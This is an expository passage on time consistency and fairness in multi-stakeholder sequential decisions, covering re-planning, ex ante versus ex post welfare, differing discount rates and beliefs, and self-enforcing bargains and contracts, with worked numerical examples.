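Measuring rewards after deployment is easy in a video game or in online trading, where the same software calculates them before and after. It is harder for robots. Researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle liquids sometimes measure success with thermal cameras, motion-capture equipment or accelerometers that would be too expensive to install everywhere the robot works. A simulator can calculate rewards from internal variables that no sensor measures in the real world. Even where the right sensors exist, they can fail while the robot's other sensors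 keep working.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the reward from the state, the action and the next state. The true rewards are available during training, so this is an ordinary prediction problem, and easier than inferring rewards from people's preferences or demonstrations. Predicted average rewards can be what the record should contain anyway for ex ante welfare, but they can leave out the information that the policy needs for ex post welfare.

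The paper shows this by adding a safe route, which always leads to (3, 3), to its two-step example. On the original, uncertain route, chance first gives (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the agent then chooses either pair to add. Welfare is the smaller total. An agent that observes the first reward should take the uncertain route, since it can always finish with (4, 4). Suppose the agent learns this policy but has to use predicted rewards after deployment, and the model predicts the average, (2, 2), whichever reward occurred. The agent never saw this record in training and cannot tell who is behind, so its expected welfare is only 2, the same as for the memoryless agent in the original example. An agent trained with the predicted rewards from the beginning would take the safe route and get 3.

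If the true rewards will be missing after deployment, Vamplew and Foale recommend training the policy on the reward model's predictions too. The verifier should also use these predictions in place of the true rewards. A proof that the first policy achieves 4 is correct when the rewards are accurate, but the deployed policy achieves only 2.

Partly reliable measurements fall between these cases. Suppose a meter correctly identifies who received the first reward with probability $q$, and the agent acts on its reading. The uncertain route is then worth $4q$, so it beats the safe route only if $q$ is above 3/4. The best policy therefore depends on the meter's accuracy, so the verifier needs evidence about that accuracy as well as the transition probabilities.

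The verifier can account for measurement errors by tracking two reward vectors in the product: the recorded totals, which the controller acts on, and the true totals, which the specification applies to. If the errors have a known limit, a simpler calculation may be enough. When each recorded reward is within $e$ of the true reward, each recorded total is within $eT$ of the true total after $T$ steps. A proof that everyone's recorded total reaches 40 then guarantees true totals of at least $40 - eT$, which is 39 if $e$ is 0.01 and the run has 100 steps.

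Errors that always favour the same person are the most harmful because they add up. If the meter misses a tenth of Sam's rewards, a policy that equalises the recorded totals at 90 each has actually given Sam 100. The gap grows with the length of the run, even though the record always looks balanced.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed system to check whether its observations still fit the world model, as does Ammann. The timing of these checks matters when a policy depends on its record. In the example with two routes, suppose that the meter works perfectly 90% of the time and otherwise gives no information. An agent that takes the uncertain route without testing the meter has an expected welfare of 3.8. If it tests the meter first and takes the safe route when the test fails, its expected welfare is 3.9. If it discovers the fault only after the first reward, it can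 no longer take the safe route.

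## Why later re-planning departs from the original plan

A proof about a policy applies only if the decision-maker follows that policy to the end. Many decision-makers re-plan part-way through because a budget year has ended, a new committee has taken over, or their software recalculates at every step. The new plan can differ from the rest of the old one even if nothing unexpected has happened.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time will follow that plan when free to reconsider it, even if all their expectations come true. The person in his model weights each date by its distance from the present. He proved that, in general, the person will keep to the plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate. Suppose the weights are 1 for today, 0.5 for tomorrow and 0.45 for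 the day after. Today, the person prefers 12 units in two days (worth 5.4) to 10 units tomorrow (worth 5). The next day, the 10 units are worth 10 and the 12 are worth 6, so the person takes the 10.

A plan is time consistent if re-optimising for the stated objective later gives no reason to depart from it. Checking this requires knowing what the objective means at every later date. Part-way through a run, "maximise Nash welfare" could refer to the rewards still to come, totals that include past rewards, or the totals everyone could expect at the start. The best action can depend on which of these is meant.

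### Forgetting the past

Suppose Ruth already has 4 units and Sam has none, and the last step offers them (3, 3) or (0, 6). The final totals would be (7, 3) or (4, 6), with products of 21 and 24, so a planner who maximises Nash welfare, the product of the totals, plans to choose (0, 6). If the planner re-plans at the last step and counts only the units from that step, the products are 9 and 0, and the planner chooses (3, 3) instead.

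If Sam went without at first because the last step was going to make up for it, the fresh bargain is unfair to him. One can still defend judging each step separately, using the earlier arguments for per-period fairness, but then the first step should have been judged separately too.

A planner with a complete record of past rewards can also depart from the original plan by restarting the discounting. In an earlier example, the discount factor was 1/2, welfare was the minimum, the accumulated vector was (1, 0), and the last action could yield (3, 3) or (0, 4). At step 3 these rewards have a weight of 1/8, so (0, 4) is better. A planner who counts them at full weight, as present rewards, compares totals of (4, 3) and (1, 4) and chooses (3, 3). Strotz's constant rate is therefore not enough to keep later choices consistent with the original plan when the welfare function is concave. The planner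 must also either keep the original weights or rescale past rewards, as the stock method does.

If the planner does this correctly, ex post welfare is time consistent. Let $y$ be an augmented state that the run may reach at step $t$, and let $V_t^\pi(y)$ be the expected final welfare if the decision-maker follows policy $\pi$ from there. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[W(\mathbf{R})] = \sum_y \Pr(y)\, V_t^\pi(y).$$

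Later choices affect only the values $V_t^\pi(y)$, because earlier choices determine the probabilities. If a better continuation existed at some reachable $y$, switching to it would raise the whole sum, so the original policy could not have been optimal. In the example, a planner who knows that Ruth has 4 units will choose (0, 6) whether deciding at the start or at the last step.

### The parent, the treat and the second toss

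Ex ante welfare can fail this test even when the decision-maker remembers everything. The best-known example comes from *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989), and *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells it. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, so she tosses one, and Abby wins. Ben points out that, by his mother's own preferences, another toss would now be better than giving the treat to Abby, but she replies that he has had his chance.

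Ben's argument is correct if she re-optimises ex ante welfare. After Abby wins the first toss, giving Abby the treat yields returns of (1, 0), with a geometric mean of 0, while tossing again yields expected returns of (0.5, 0.5), with a geometric mean of 0.5. Recording the result of the first toss doesn't help, because neither child has received anything yet.

If Ben had won, Abby could have made the same argument. A mother who always accepts it keeps the children's chances equal but never hands over the treat. If the treat is an ice cream, she will keep tossing until it melts, because any chance for both children scores higher than certainty for one.

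The problem arises because ex ante welfare averages the returns before applying $W$. Writing $\mathbf{V}(y)$ for the expected returns in branch $y$, the welfare of the plan is

$$W\Big(\sum_y \Pr(y)\, \mathbf{V}(y)\Big),$$

which is not an average of the branches' separate welfare levels. An unequal result in one branch can be acceptable because the opposite result was possible in another. Once the coin has landed, only one branch is left, and a planner who looks only at that branch no longer sees the balance.

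Re-planning can also depart from the original plan when nobody wants a lottery. In the earlier example, the assistant promises Sam 8 of 10 units if a coin lands tails, but after it lands tails, an equal division looks better. If everyone knows that the assistant will switch, ex ante welfare falls from 5 to about 4.77.

### Whether a lost chance still counts

Peter Hammond and others have used examples of this kind to argue that rational people should maximise expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson explain the argument in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. One of its premises is consequentialism, which here means that a choice may depend only on what can still happen. After Abby wins, the mother is in the same position as if she had picked Abby without a toss. If she would toss a coin in that position, she should toss again now; otherwise, she had no reason to prefer the coin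 in the first place. Someone who accepts this has to give up the strict preference for a coin toss, which ex post welfare also rules out.

The mother rejects the premise in her reply. She takes into account that Ben had a chance and lost it, which philosophers call being resolute. Bradley and Stefánsson defend this by calculating the overall chances. If she tosses again only when Abby wins the first toss, Ben's overall chance of the treat is 3/4 and Abby's is 1/4. She made the original toss to give them equal chances, and that same aim is a reason not to toss again.

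This is a good answer to Ben, who wants another toss only when he loses. The answer doesn't rule out tossing again whoever wins, which keeps the chances equal. But doing that wastes time and may waste the treat.

The disagreement is about which parts of the past can matter. A consequentialist can take past rewards into account because Ruth's earlier cakes are part of what she ends up with, whereas Ben's lost chance leaves him with nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson think that chances can be valuable in themselves, and that taking the treat back from Abby would therefore destroy a benefit both children had received. If the fair toss counts as part of the outcome, as in Fleurbaey's reply to Diamond's supporters, the mother can keep to her plan without violating consequentialism, at least formally.

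Andreoni and colleagues tested what people do in such cases. Students at the University of California, San Diego divided lottery tickets between two poor households in Kenya, and the household with the winning ticket received $10. A computer had already distributed 10 of the 20 tickets, often unequally, and the student distributed the other 10. Students who chose before the draw mostly used their tickets to equalize the households' totals. Among students who first learned that one of their own tickets had won, the most common choice was to split their 10 tickets evenly, ignoring the computer's tickets.

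Many people equalised the totals before the draw and then, when the researchers unexpectedly let them revise, split their own tickets evenly. If one household holds all of the computer's tickets, the even split raises its overall chance of winning from 50% to 75%. People who tended to switch also tended to want to keep the freedom to do so, and many requested the same reallocation when the researchers asked for instructions in advance. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a simple, consistently applied rule of making things equal from wherever they now stand, rather than a failure of self-control.

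The experiment is good evidence that people may not accept the result of a fair lottery once they know who won. It doesn't show that overturning the result is justified, since the people who switched also undid the equal chances they had chosen.

### Keeping to the plan

The most direct remedy is commitment, which Strotz calls precommitment. His examples include savings schemes with poor returns and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though the delay cost him interest. The mother could give the treat to a neighbour with instructions to toss a coin and hand it to the winner. Strotz thought people didn't commit more often because they were unsure what they would want or what options they would have. For example, the neighbour's instructions would be a mistake if Abby turned out to be allergic to the treat.

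Someone who cannot commit to a plan can follow what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those that one will actually carry out. This can produce less welfare than commitment would. In an example from Bradley and Stefánsson, a decision-maker can give one unit to the first of three people, or toss a coin between the other two and give the winner slightly less than one unit. If the winner would get 0.9 and welfare is the sum of the square roots of the expected returns, then before the toss the coin plan has a welfare of $2\sqrt{0.45}$, about 1.34, compared with 1 for giving the unit to the first person. Once the coin has landed, however, giving 0.9 to the winner has a welfare of only about 0.95, so the decision-maker will want to give the unit to the first person after all. A consistent planner foresees this and gives the unit to the first person without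 tossing the coin, for a welfare of 1 instead of the 1.34 available to a resolute planner, who would toss the coin and stick to the plan.

Freezing the weights is a less rigid form of commitment. As shown earlier, an ex ante optimum maximises a weighted sum whose weights are the gradient of $W$ at the optimum. The decision-maker can calculate these weights once and use them for the rest of the run. In the two-state example from Lu and colleagues, a run that starts in state 1 has optimal expected returns of (15.5, 4), with a product of 62. A planner who re-plans from scratch whenever the run is in state 0 randomises there and gets (15.75, 3.75), with a product of about 59. With the weights frozen at 1/15.5 and 1/4, (1, 5) scores 1.31 in state 0 and (5, 1) scores 0.57, so the planner keeps to the original action without any record of past rewards.

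Frozen weights are less helpful when the plan includes a lottery. In the mother's case both weights are 2, so giving the treat to Abby, giving it to Ben and tossing again all score 2. The weights give her no reason to prefer the original plan, so she also needs a rule that breaks ties in its favor. Frozen weights also don't adjust for misfortunes that the model left out, so if Sam unexpectedly loses everything in a flood, his weight stays the same.

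A different approach is to define welfare recursively, so that today's welfare depends on the possible levels of welfare one step later. For measures of financial risk, time consistency is equivalent to this kind of recursion, a standard result recalled in *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem* (Kováčová and Rudloff, 2018). Ex post welfare on augmented states is recursive in this way, and takes the expectation of the later levels.

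A drawback of a recursive measure is that it can't rank a coin toss for the treat above giving the treat directly to Abby or Ben. Suppose that "Abby has the treat" and "Ben has the treat" both have welfare $v$. The welfare of the toss depends only on these two numbers, so it is also $v$ under any combining rule that assigns $v$ to a guaranteed $v$. A decision-maker who wants equal chances to count has to keep some information about the branches that did not happen.

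### Planning with whole sets

Kováčová and Rudloff consider an investor who wants high expected final wealth and low risk. The usual method combines the two goals into a single number with a fixed weight, which gives a plan that the investor will later want to change. They instead calculate the set of all achievable combinations of expected wealth and risk for every date and level of wealth. They prove that each set can be calculated from the sets one step later, which gives a version of Bellman's equation for sets.

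For stakeholders and undiscounted expected returns, the corresponding recursion is

$$\mathcal{V}_t(s) = \operatorname{conv} \bigcup_a \Big\{ \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathbf{v}_{s'} \;:\; \mathbf{v}_{s'} \in \mathcal{V}_{t+1}(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{V}_t(s)$ is the set of expected return vectors the planner can still achieve from state $s$, and "conv" adds all lotteries between them. The planner applies $W$ once, at the start, to pick a vector from the first set. That choice also fixes a target vector $\mathbf{v}_{s'}$ for every state that may come next. The mother's target at the start is (0.5, 0.5), the average of her targets of (1, 0) after heads and (0, 1) after tails. After heads, her target is (1, 0), so she gives the treat to Abby.

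This plan is consistent in a weaker sense than before. Kováčová and Rudloff prove that if an investor's plan is efficient at the start, no later alternative will be strictly better on both goals in every situation that could have arisen by then. For the mother, giving the treat to Ben after heads would also be efficient, and she rules it out only because of the recorded target.

The sets are also harder to compute than single values. Kováčová and Rudloff keep the calculation manageable with risk measures that scale with wealth, so they need only one set for each date and market situation. They solved an example with two assets and 2,500 trading days.

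They also show that every efficient plan has a sequence of weights under which the rest of the plan maximises a weighted sum at each date. These weights can change with time and events. If the market rises, for example, the investor has already secured part of the return she wanted, so her attitude to the remaining risk can change without contradicting her original choice. *Time consistency for scalar multivariate risk measures* (2018) reaches a similar result for other risk problems and suggests that moving weights are fundamental to Bellman's principle when there are several objectives.

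For expected returns, the weights can stay fixed if all stakeholders have the same discount factor and the same beliefs. Otherwise, the weights have to change, even if welfare is a plain weighted sum.

### Different discount rates

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with two objectives, work and play. Each day the agent chooses one. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted returns.

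| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and again prefers to play first, so it postpones work every day and ends up with 1.00, the lowest total in the table. Each objective would be time consistent by itself because it has a constant discount rate, but their sum has no single constant rate and so fails Strotz's condition for time consistency.

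Pitis proves that this problem is general. The theorem combines the following requirements:

- Harsanyi's two conditions hold (expected utility for everyone, and indifference whenever every stakeholder is indifferent).
- Each stakeholder, and the combined ranking, is time consistent and judges the future by the current state.
- The method works for every set of individual preferences, and each stakeholder's preferences can make a difference.

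If there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no combined ranking meets all the requirements. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, with weights $w_i$ that are the same in every state. Suppose two plans start with the same action, and their values for stakeholder $i$ differ by $\Delta_i$ when measured from the next step. Measured from today, their combined values differ by $\sum_i w_i \gamma_i \Delta_i$. Time consistency requires this difference to be $\gamma \sum_i w_i \Delta_i$ for some common factor $\gamma$. The two expressions agree for all possible $\Delta_i$ only if every $\gamma_i$ equals $\gamma$.

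The agent can keep to its original plan if it multiplies each stakeholder's weight by that stakeholder's own discount factor after every step. On the second day, play then has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working every day from then on scores $0.9 \times 3.00 = 2.70$, while playing one more day first scores $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.70 = 2.68$, so the agent starts work as planned.

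Pitis describes the solution as history-dependent, and it requires one extra number per objective. With constant discount factors, though, the weights after $t$ steps are $w_i \gamma_i^t$, so the agent only needs to know $t$. It needs a record of the past only if the discount factors depend on states and actions.

Under this fix, the ratio of play's weight to work's falls to about 0.3% of its starting value after ten days. The first day's preferences decide everything that follows, which is hard to justify if the later steps affect other people, or the same people with new preferences. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which sets each new weight to a mixture of the old, discounted weight and a fresh one. The parameter $\eta$ is the share that comes from the old weight.

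In one test, the agent's preferences gradually changed so that it came to value play only if it was occasional. With $\eta = 1$, it played once and then worked forever, for a value of 3.200 measured by its first-day preferences. With $\eta = 0.9$, it played once, worked for 14 days and then played every tenth day, for a value of 3.105. With $\eta = 0$, it played for the first five days, and the value fell to 2.635. So in this case, a small departure from strict time consistency lowered the value by about 3% and still let later preferences influence the plan.

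### Different beliefs

Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights can also fail when people disagree about the facts. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, because each is 90% confident in the colour that gives them the cake. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which works like a bet on the colour. But if the robot re-plans with fixed equal weights after seeing a red cake, it halves the cake. No other fixed weights produce the second policy either. The robot gives everything to Alice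 if her weight is above two thirds, gives everything to Bob if her weight is below one third, and halves the cake in between. Breaking ties at the boundaries according to the colour doesn't give both an expected 27.

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal, by the stakeholders' own beliefs, exactly when it maximises a weighted sum whose weights depend on how well each stakeholder predicted the observations. After each observation, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given the observation. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each, and Alice gave a red cake a probability of 0.9 while Bob gave it 0.1. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, and halving it scores 10. The robot must also use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action will serve that person.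 If everyone shares the same beliefs, all the weights change in the same proportion, so fixed weights are enough.

The rules for discounting and for beliefs fit together. If the objective at the start is $\sum_i w_i \mathbb{E}_i[R_i]$, where $\mathbb{E}_i$ uses stakeholder $i$'s beliefs, then after $t$ steps with observations $h$ the weight on $i$'s remaining return is

$$w_i \, \gamma_i^t \, P_i(h).$$

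$P_i(h)$ is the probability $i$ assigned to those observations, given the actions taken. For a concave ex ante objective, $w_i$ is the gradient weight, held fixed.

It is doubtful whether the bet benefits Alice and Bob. They both expect 27 only because their beliefs contradict each other. Whatever the true probability of a red cake, the bet produces a combined value of 30, while halving the cake produces 40. If the true probability is between one third and two thirds, both do worse on average than if they had shared. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Before building such a bet into a policy, the decision-maker should find out whether one of them has evidence that would change the other's mind.

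The rule also gives people a reason to misstate their beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this as an unsolved problem. Suppose Bob is only 60% sure that the cake will be green. If he says so, the robot still gives Alice all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, so Bob's expected utility is 18. If he instead claims to be 50% sure, Alice's weight after a red cake doesn't exceed his by enough for her to get all of it, and the robot splits it equally. Bob still gets all of a green cake, so his expected utility under his true beliefs rises to 26.

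Even with honest reports, the loser has a reason to reopen the agreement once the colour is known. If the cake is red, Bob has nothing and would gain 20 from splitting the cake in half. Critch and Russell note that such a contract depends on both parties being willing to uphold it after the bet is settled.

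## Keeping an agreement in force as circumstances change

Bob has a reason to reopen the agreement about the cake once he has lost the bet, but the robot can ignore him. Many other plans need the continued help of the people they affect, such as partners in a business, countries that share a river, or farmers who support each other after bad harvests. Any of them can ask for a new bargain or walk away.

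In the earlier example, Ruth had 4 units and Sam had none, and the plan was to finish with (0, 6) rather than (3, 3), for totals of (4, 6) and a product of 24. Now suppose the last step needs both people's cooperation, and each can get 1 unit by leaving instead. Ruth leaves because the plan offers her nothing more. The plan violates her participation constraint, the requirement that her remaining payoff never be below what leaving would give her.

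If payoffs are transferable, Sam can repair the plan by giving Ruth 1 of his 6 units. The totals are then (5, 5), with a product of 25. If payoffs are not transferable, (3, 3) is the only option that both people will accept. The totals become (7, 3), and the product drops from 24 to 21.

A lottery can give the same expected payoffs as the transfer. If Ruth and Sam choose (3, 3) with probability 1/3 and (0, 6) otherwise, Ruth expects 1 more unit and Sam expects 5. But before the draw, Ruth must give up her right to leave, because two times out of three she will get nothing.

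### When the bargain itself changes

Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution to predict or recommend agreements. It maximises the product of the parties' gains over a threat point, which is what each party would get without an agreement. Nash welfare is the special case in which everyone's threat point is zero.

In a differential game, the players' actions continuously change a shared state, such as a stock of fish. The Nash bargaining solution for the whole game may not remain the solution for the rest of it, even if everyone has kept to the agreement. In *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*, Petrosyan and Yeung credit this observation to Haurie's *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution* (1976).

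Suppose Ruth and Sam run a bakery for two years. Together they earn 10 units a year, and at the start each could earn 2 a year alone. The Nash bargaining solution splits the gain equally, so each should get 10 over the two years, and they agree that each will take 5 a year. By the end of the first year, Sam has learned Ruth's recipes and could earn 6 alone, so he does better by leaving than by accepting his 5.

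The bargain can change even when nobody wants to leave. If Sam could earn only 4 alone in the second year, he would still prefer to stay and receive 5. But the gain from working together would then be $10 - 2 - 4 = 4$, and splitting it equally would give Ruth 4 and Sam 6. Sam could ask for another unit by appealing to the same principle he and Ruth used at the start.

In 1977, Leon Petrosyan introduced dynamic stability, a condition that rules out both problems. An agreement is dynamically stable if applying the original selection principle again at any later date would lead to the rest of the same agreement, provided that everyone has kept to it so far. This is time consistency applied to a bargain. Many papers use "dynamic stability" or "time consistency" for the weaker condition that nobody ever gains by leaving. A stricter condition, agreeability, requires that nobody would gain by leaving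 even after the parties have strayed from the agreed path.

### A payment schedule that restores stability

With transferable payoffs, the parties can make an agreement dynamically stable by changing when each person gets paid. Let $\xi_{i,t}$ be the share of all remaining earnings that the agreed principle gives party $i$ at step $t$. The payments $p_{i,t}$ must add up to this share from every date onwards:

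$$\sum_{\tau \ge t} \gamma^{\tau - t} p_{i,\tau} = \xi_{i,t}.$$

Multiplying the same equation for step $t+1$ by $\gamma$ and subtracting it leaves only today's payment:

$$p_{i,t} = \xi_{i,t} - \gamma\, \xi_{i,t+1}.$$

Each party receives today's share minus tomorrow's discounted share. In the bakery, where Sam can earn 6 alone in the second year, the second-year shares are 3 for Ruth and 7 for Sam. The first-year payments are therefore $10 - 3 = 7$ for Ruth and $10 - 7 = 3$ for Sam. Both still get 10 in total, but Sam now pays for the recipes while he learns them.

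At every step, the payments also add up to today's earnings, because the shares add up to the value of all remaining earnings, which equals today's earnings plus $\gamma$ times tomorrow's value. In continuous time without discounting, each party is paid at the rate at which its remaining share falls. Petrosian (2018), in *About the Looking Forward Approach in Cooperative Differential Games with Transferable Utility*, calls this schedule by its standard name, the "imputation distribution procedure".

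The schedule is based on comparing staying with leaving, but a party may do better than either by cheating once while the others cooperate. Parilina and Zaccour (2021), in *Payment schemes for sustaining cooperation in dynamic games*, note that the usual schedule doesn't generally prevent this. The problem is worst at the last step, when the others can no longer respond. If everyone expects cheating then, nobody has a reason to cooperate at the step before, and so on back to the start.

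Their solution is to save some of the earnings and pay them out later. In one example, two people meet four times, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each earns 10 per meeting if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, while a person who cheats a cooperator earns 15. After any cheating, cooperation ends and the cheater loses the saved money. These payments to each person make honesty at least as good as cheating at every meeting:

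| Schedule | Meeting 1 | Meeting 2 | Meeting 3 | Meeting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save as late as possible | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Save from the start | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 28.2 |

Under the late schedule, each person saves 4.5 at the third meeting. With interest this becomes 5, which raises the last payment from 10 to 15, the amount a cheater could get. Both schedules have the same discounted value, but people who need money early will prefer to save late.

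The method works only if the parties meet enough times and are patient enough. With these numbers, the discount factor must be at least about 0.48 for four meetings and 0.83 for two. If the payoff were 12 for cooperation and 11 for mutual cheating, no discount factor below 1 would be enough for four meetings or fewer. The parties also need somebody trustworthy to hold the savings, so the method replaces a binding agreement about everyone's actions with one about a single account.

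Petrosyan and Yeung use a similar idea when the parties cannot pay each other but can delay their own payoffs. Suppose the agreement has $T$ steps and no discounting. Let $D_{i,t}$ be what leaving at step $t$ is worth to party $i$, with $D_{i,T} = 0$, and let $F_i$ be the party's total gain from the agreement compared with never joining it. A discrete version of their formula pays

$$\frac{F_i}{T} + D_{i,t} - D_{i,t+1}$$

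at each step. The payments still due at step $t$ then add up to $D_{i,t} + (1 - t/T)F_i$, so staying is never worse than leaving, and each party's total is the same as before.

In the opening example, Ruth could leave 1 of her first 4 units with a neighbour as a deposit, which she would forfeit if she left the agreement. She would then no longer gain by leaving, and the totals would stay at (4, 6) without any payment from Sam. The deposit has to be in place before the last step, and it works only for payoffs that people can store, which rules out goods such as a country's clean air this year.

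### How long an agreement lasts without transfers

Parties that can neither pay each other nor delay their own payoffs can still choose which actions to take. They commonly agree on a weight for each party at the start and maximise the weighted sum of their payoffs. In *Stability and negotiation of long-term agreements in cooperative difference games*, Parilina, Reddy and Zaccour (2020) show how to calculate in advance how long such an agreement will last. For each date, they compare every party's remaining payoff under the agreement with what that party would get if everyone acted alone from then on. The agreement breaks at the first date when some party would get more that way.

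They apply the method to two countries that share a stock of pollution over seven stages. A quarter of the stock disappears naturally at each stage, and each country also suffers damage from the stock left at the end. The table shows when three standard bargains break down as this final damage becomes more severe for the second country. The egalitarian bargain gives both countries equal gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargain gives each the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

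| Final damage factor (first country, second country) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | lasts to the end | lasts to the end | lasts to the end |
| 1 and 2.3 | stage 4 | stage 4 | stage 4 |
| 1 and 4 | stage 2 | stage 2 | stage 3 |

As the end approaches, the second country wants deeper cuts in emissions, and the first country gets nothing in return for making them. With factors of 1 and 2.3, both countries initially accept any weight on the first country's costs between about 0.54 and 0.59. By stage 6, that weight would have to be between 0.61 and 0.70, so no constant weight is acceptable to both throughout.

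These figures assume that countries acting alone would fix their emissions in advance. If they would react to the pollution level, both would lose more from a breakdown, and in the case with factors of 1 and 4 each bargain would last one stage longer. The countries could also sign an agreement for the longest period it can survive and then negotiate a new one.

### Bargaining again at every step

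The parties can plan in advance to change the weights. Yeung and Petrosyan, in *On Subgame Consistent Solution for NTU Cooperative Stochastic Dynamic Games*, work backwards from the last stage, where they choose weights that satisfy the agreed principle, such as the Nash bargaining solution, and calculate everyone's payoffs. At each earlier stage, they take the later payoffs as given and choose new weights by the same principle, so the principle holds at every stage.

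Sorger (2006), in *Recursive Nash bargaining over a productive asset*, had earlier applied repeated Nash bargaining to an asset that two or more parties use over time. In general form, the parties in state $s$ choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\prod_i \Big( r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s') - D_i(s) \Big),$$

where $V_i(s')$ is what party $i$ will get from later bargains and $D_i(s)$ is the threat point. This looks like the Bellman equation, but it has a separate value for each party.

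Anticipating that an agreement will fail can lead to a better first choice. Suppose the first step in the opening example had offered a choice between (4, 0) and (2, 1.5). With a binding agreement, Ruth and Sam's best plan is (4, 0) followed by (0, 6), for a product of 24. Without transfers or deposits, they know that the last step will be (3, 3), so they should choose (2, 1.5) first, for totals of (5, 4.5) and a product of 22.5. If they start with (4, 0) and the last step is then (3, 3), their totals are (7, 3) and the product is only 21.

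Changing the weights may leave everyone worse off than another plan would, but the parties could not keep to that plan because somebody would later insist on applying the principle afresh. Yeung and Petrosyan accept this loss because they consider reaching an agreement more important than full efficiency. That is reasonable if the alternative is a breakdown, but the parties should first check whether a transfer or a deposit could support the better plan.

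Marín-Solano (2022), in *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency*, gives each party's changing weight as its bargaining power divided by its gain over the threat point. If Ruth and Sam have equal power and their gains are 2 and 4, a further unit for Ruth counts twice as much as one for Sam. If Ruth receives a better outside offer, her gain from the agreement shrinks and her weight rises.

### Contracts with limited commitment

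Bargaining again at every step may change the agreement more often than necessary. Economists who study limited commitment look for the best contract that nobody will ever want to leave. Under such a contract, promises can carry over from one year to the next, and the weights change only when somebody would otherwise leave.

Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, show how to compute such contracts. Suppose the planner maximises a weighted sum of expected discounted utilities, with initial weights $w_i$. If $c_{i,t}$ is what person $i$ consumes at step $t$, the participation constraint is

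$$\mathbb{E}_t \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k u_i(c_{i,t+k}) \ge D_i(s_t).$$

The ordinary Bellman equation fails here because the planner's promises about the future limit what it can do now. If it promises Ruth more next year, she will accept less today.

The solution uses Lagrange multipliers, numbers that measure how much each constraint costs the planner. Let $\gamma^t \lambda_{i,t}$ be the multiplier on person $i$'s constraint at step $t$. It is zero unless the constraint binds, which means that the person is just willing to stay. A constraint at step $\tau$ involves utility at every later step $t$, with a factor of $\gamma^\tau \lambda_{i,\tau} \cdot \gamma^{t-\tau} = \gamma^t \lambda_{i,\tau}$. Collecting all the terms that contain $u_i(c_{i,t})$ gives person $i$ a total weight of

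$$M_{i,t} = w_i + \sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \lambda_{i,\tau}.$$

A person's weight therefore rises permanently when their constraint binds. The planner can make optimal decisions from the environment state and the current weights, so the weights become part of the state. Only their ratios matter, so $n$ people need $n-1$ numbers. A planner who maximises ex post welfare subject to participation constraints generally needs both these weights, which record what the planner has promised, and the accumulated reward vector, which records what people have received.

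Suppose Ruth and Sam farm neighbouring fields. Each year, with equal probability, their harvests are (8, 2), (2, 8) or (5, 5). They cannot store food, their utility is the logarithm of what they eat, and anyone who leaves the agreement farms alone for ever. If a court could enforce the contract, each would eat 5 units every year. Without a court and with a discount factor of 0.7, Ruth would rather leave than give away 3 units after a good harvest. Starting from equal weights, the best contract nobody will leave works as follows:

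| Year | Harvests (Ruth, Sam) | Ruth's weight divided by Sam's | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5) | 1 | (5, 5) |
| 2 | (8, 2) | 1.24 | (5.55, 4.45) |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 1.24 | (5.55, 4.45) |
| 4 | (2, 8) | 0.80 | (4.45, 5.55) |

The harvests are the same in years 1 and 3, but consumption differs. In year 2, Ruth gives up part of her harvest in return for a larger share until Sam next has a good year. Going back to equal weights in year 3 would break the planner's promise to her. If Ruth had expected that, she would have demanded more in year 2. In the 1998 version of their paper, Marcet and Marimon describe time inconsistency as the temptation to reset the accumulated multipliers to zero.

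Patience determines whether these changes continue. In the example, equal consumption every year is possible without a court if the discount factor is at least about 0.76. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment*, finds more generally that sufficiently patient people should share risk perfectly in the long run, while less patient people should never do so. An earlier paper, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, shows that if any allocation with perfect risk sharing can survive without enforcement, every efficient contract eventually settles on one.

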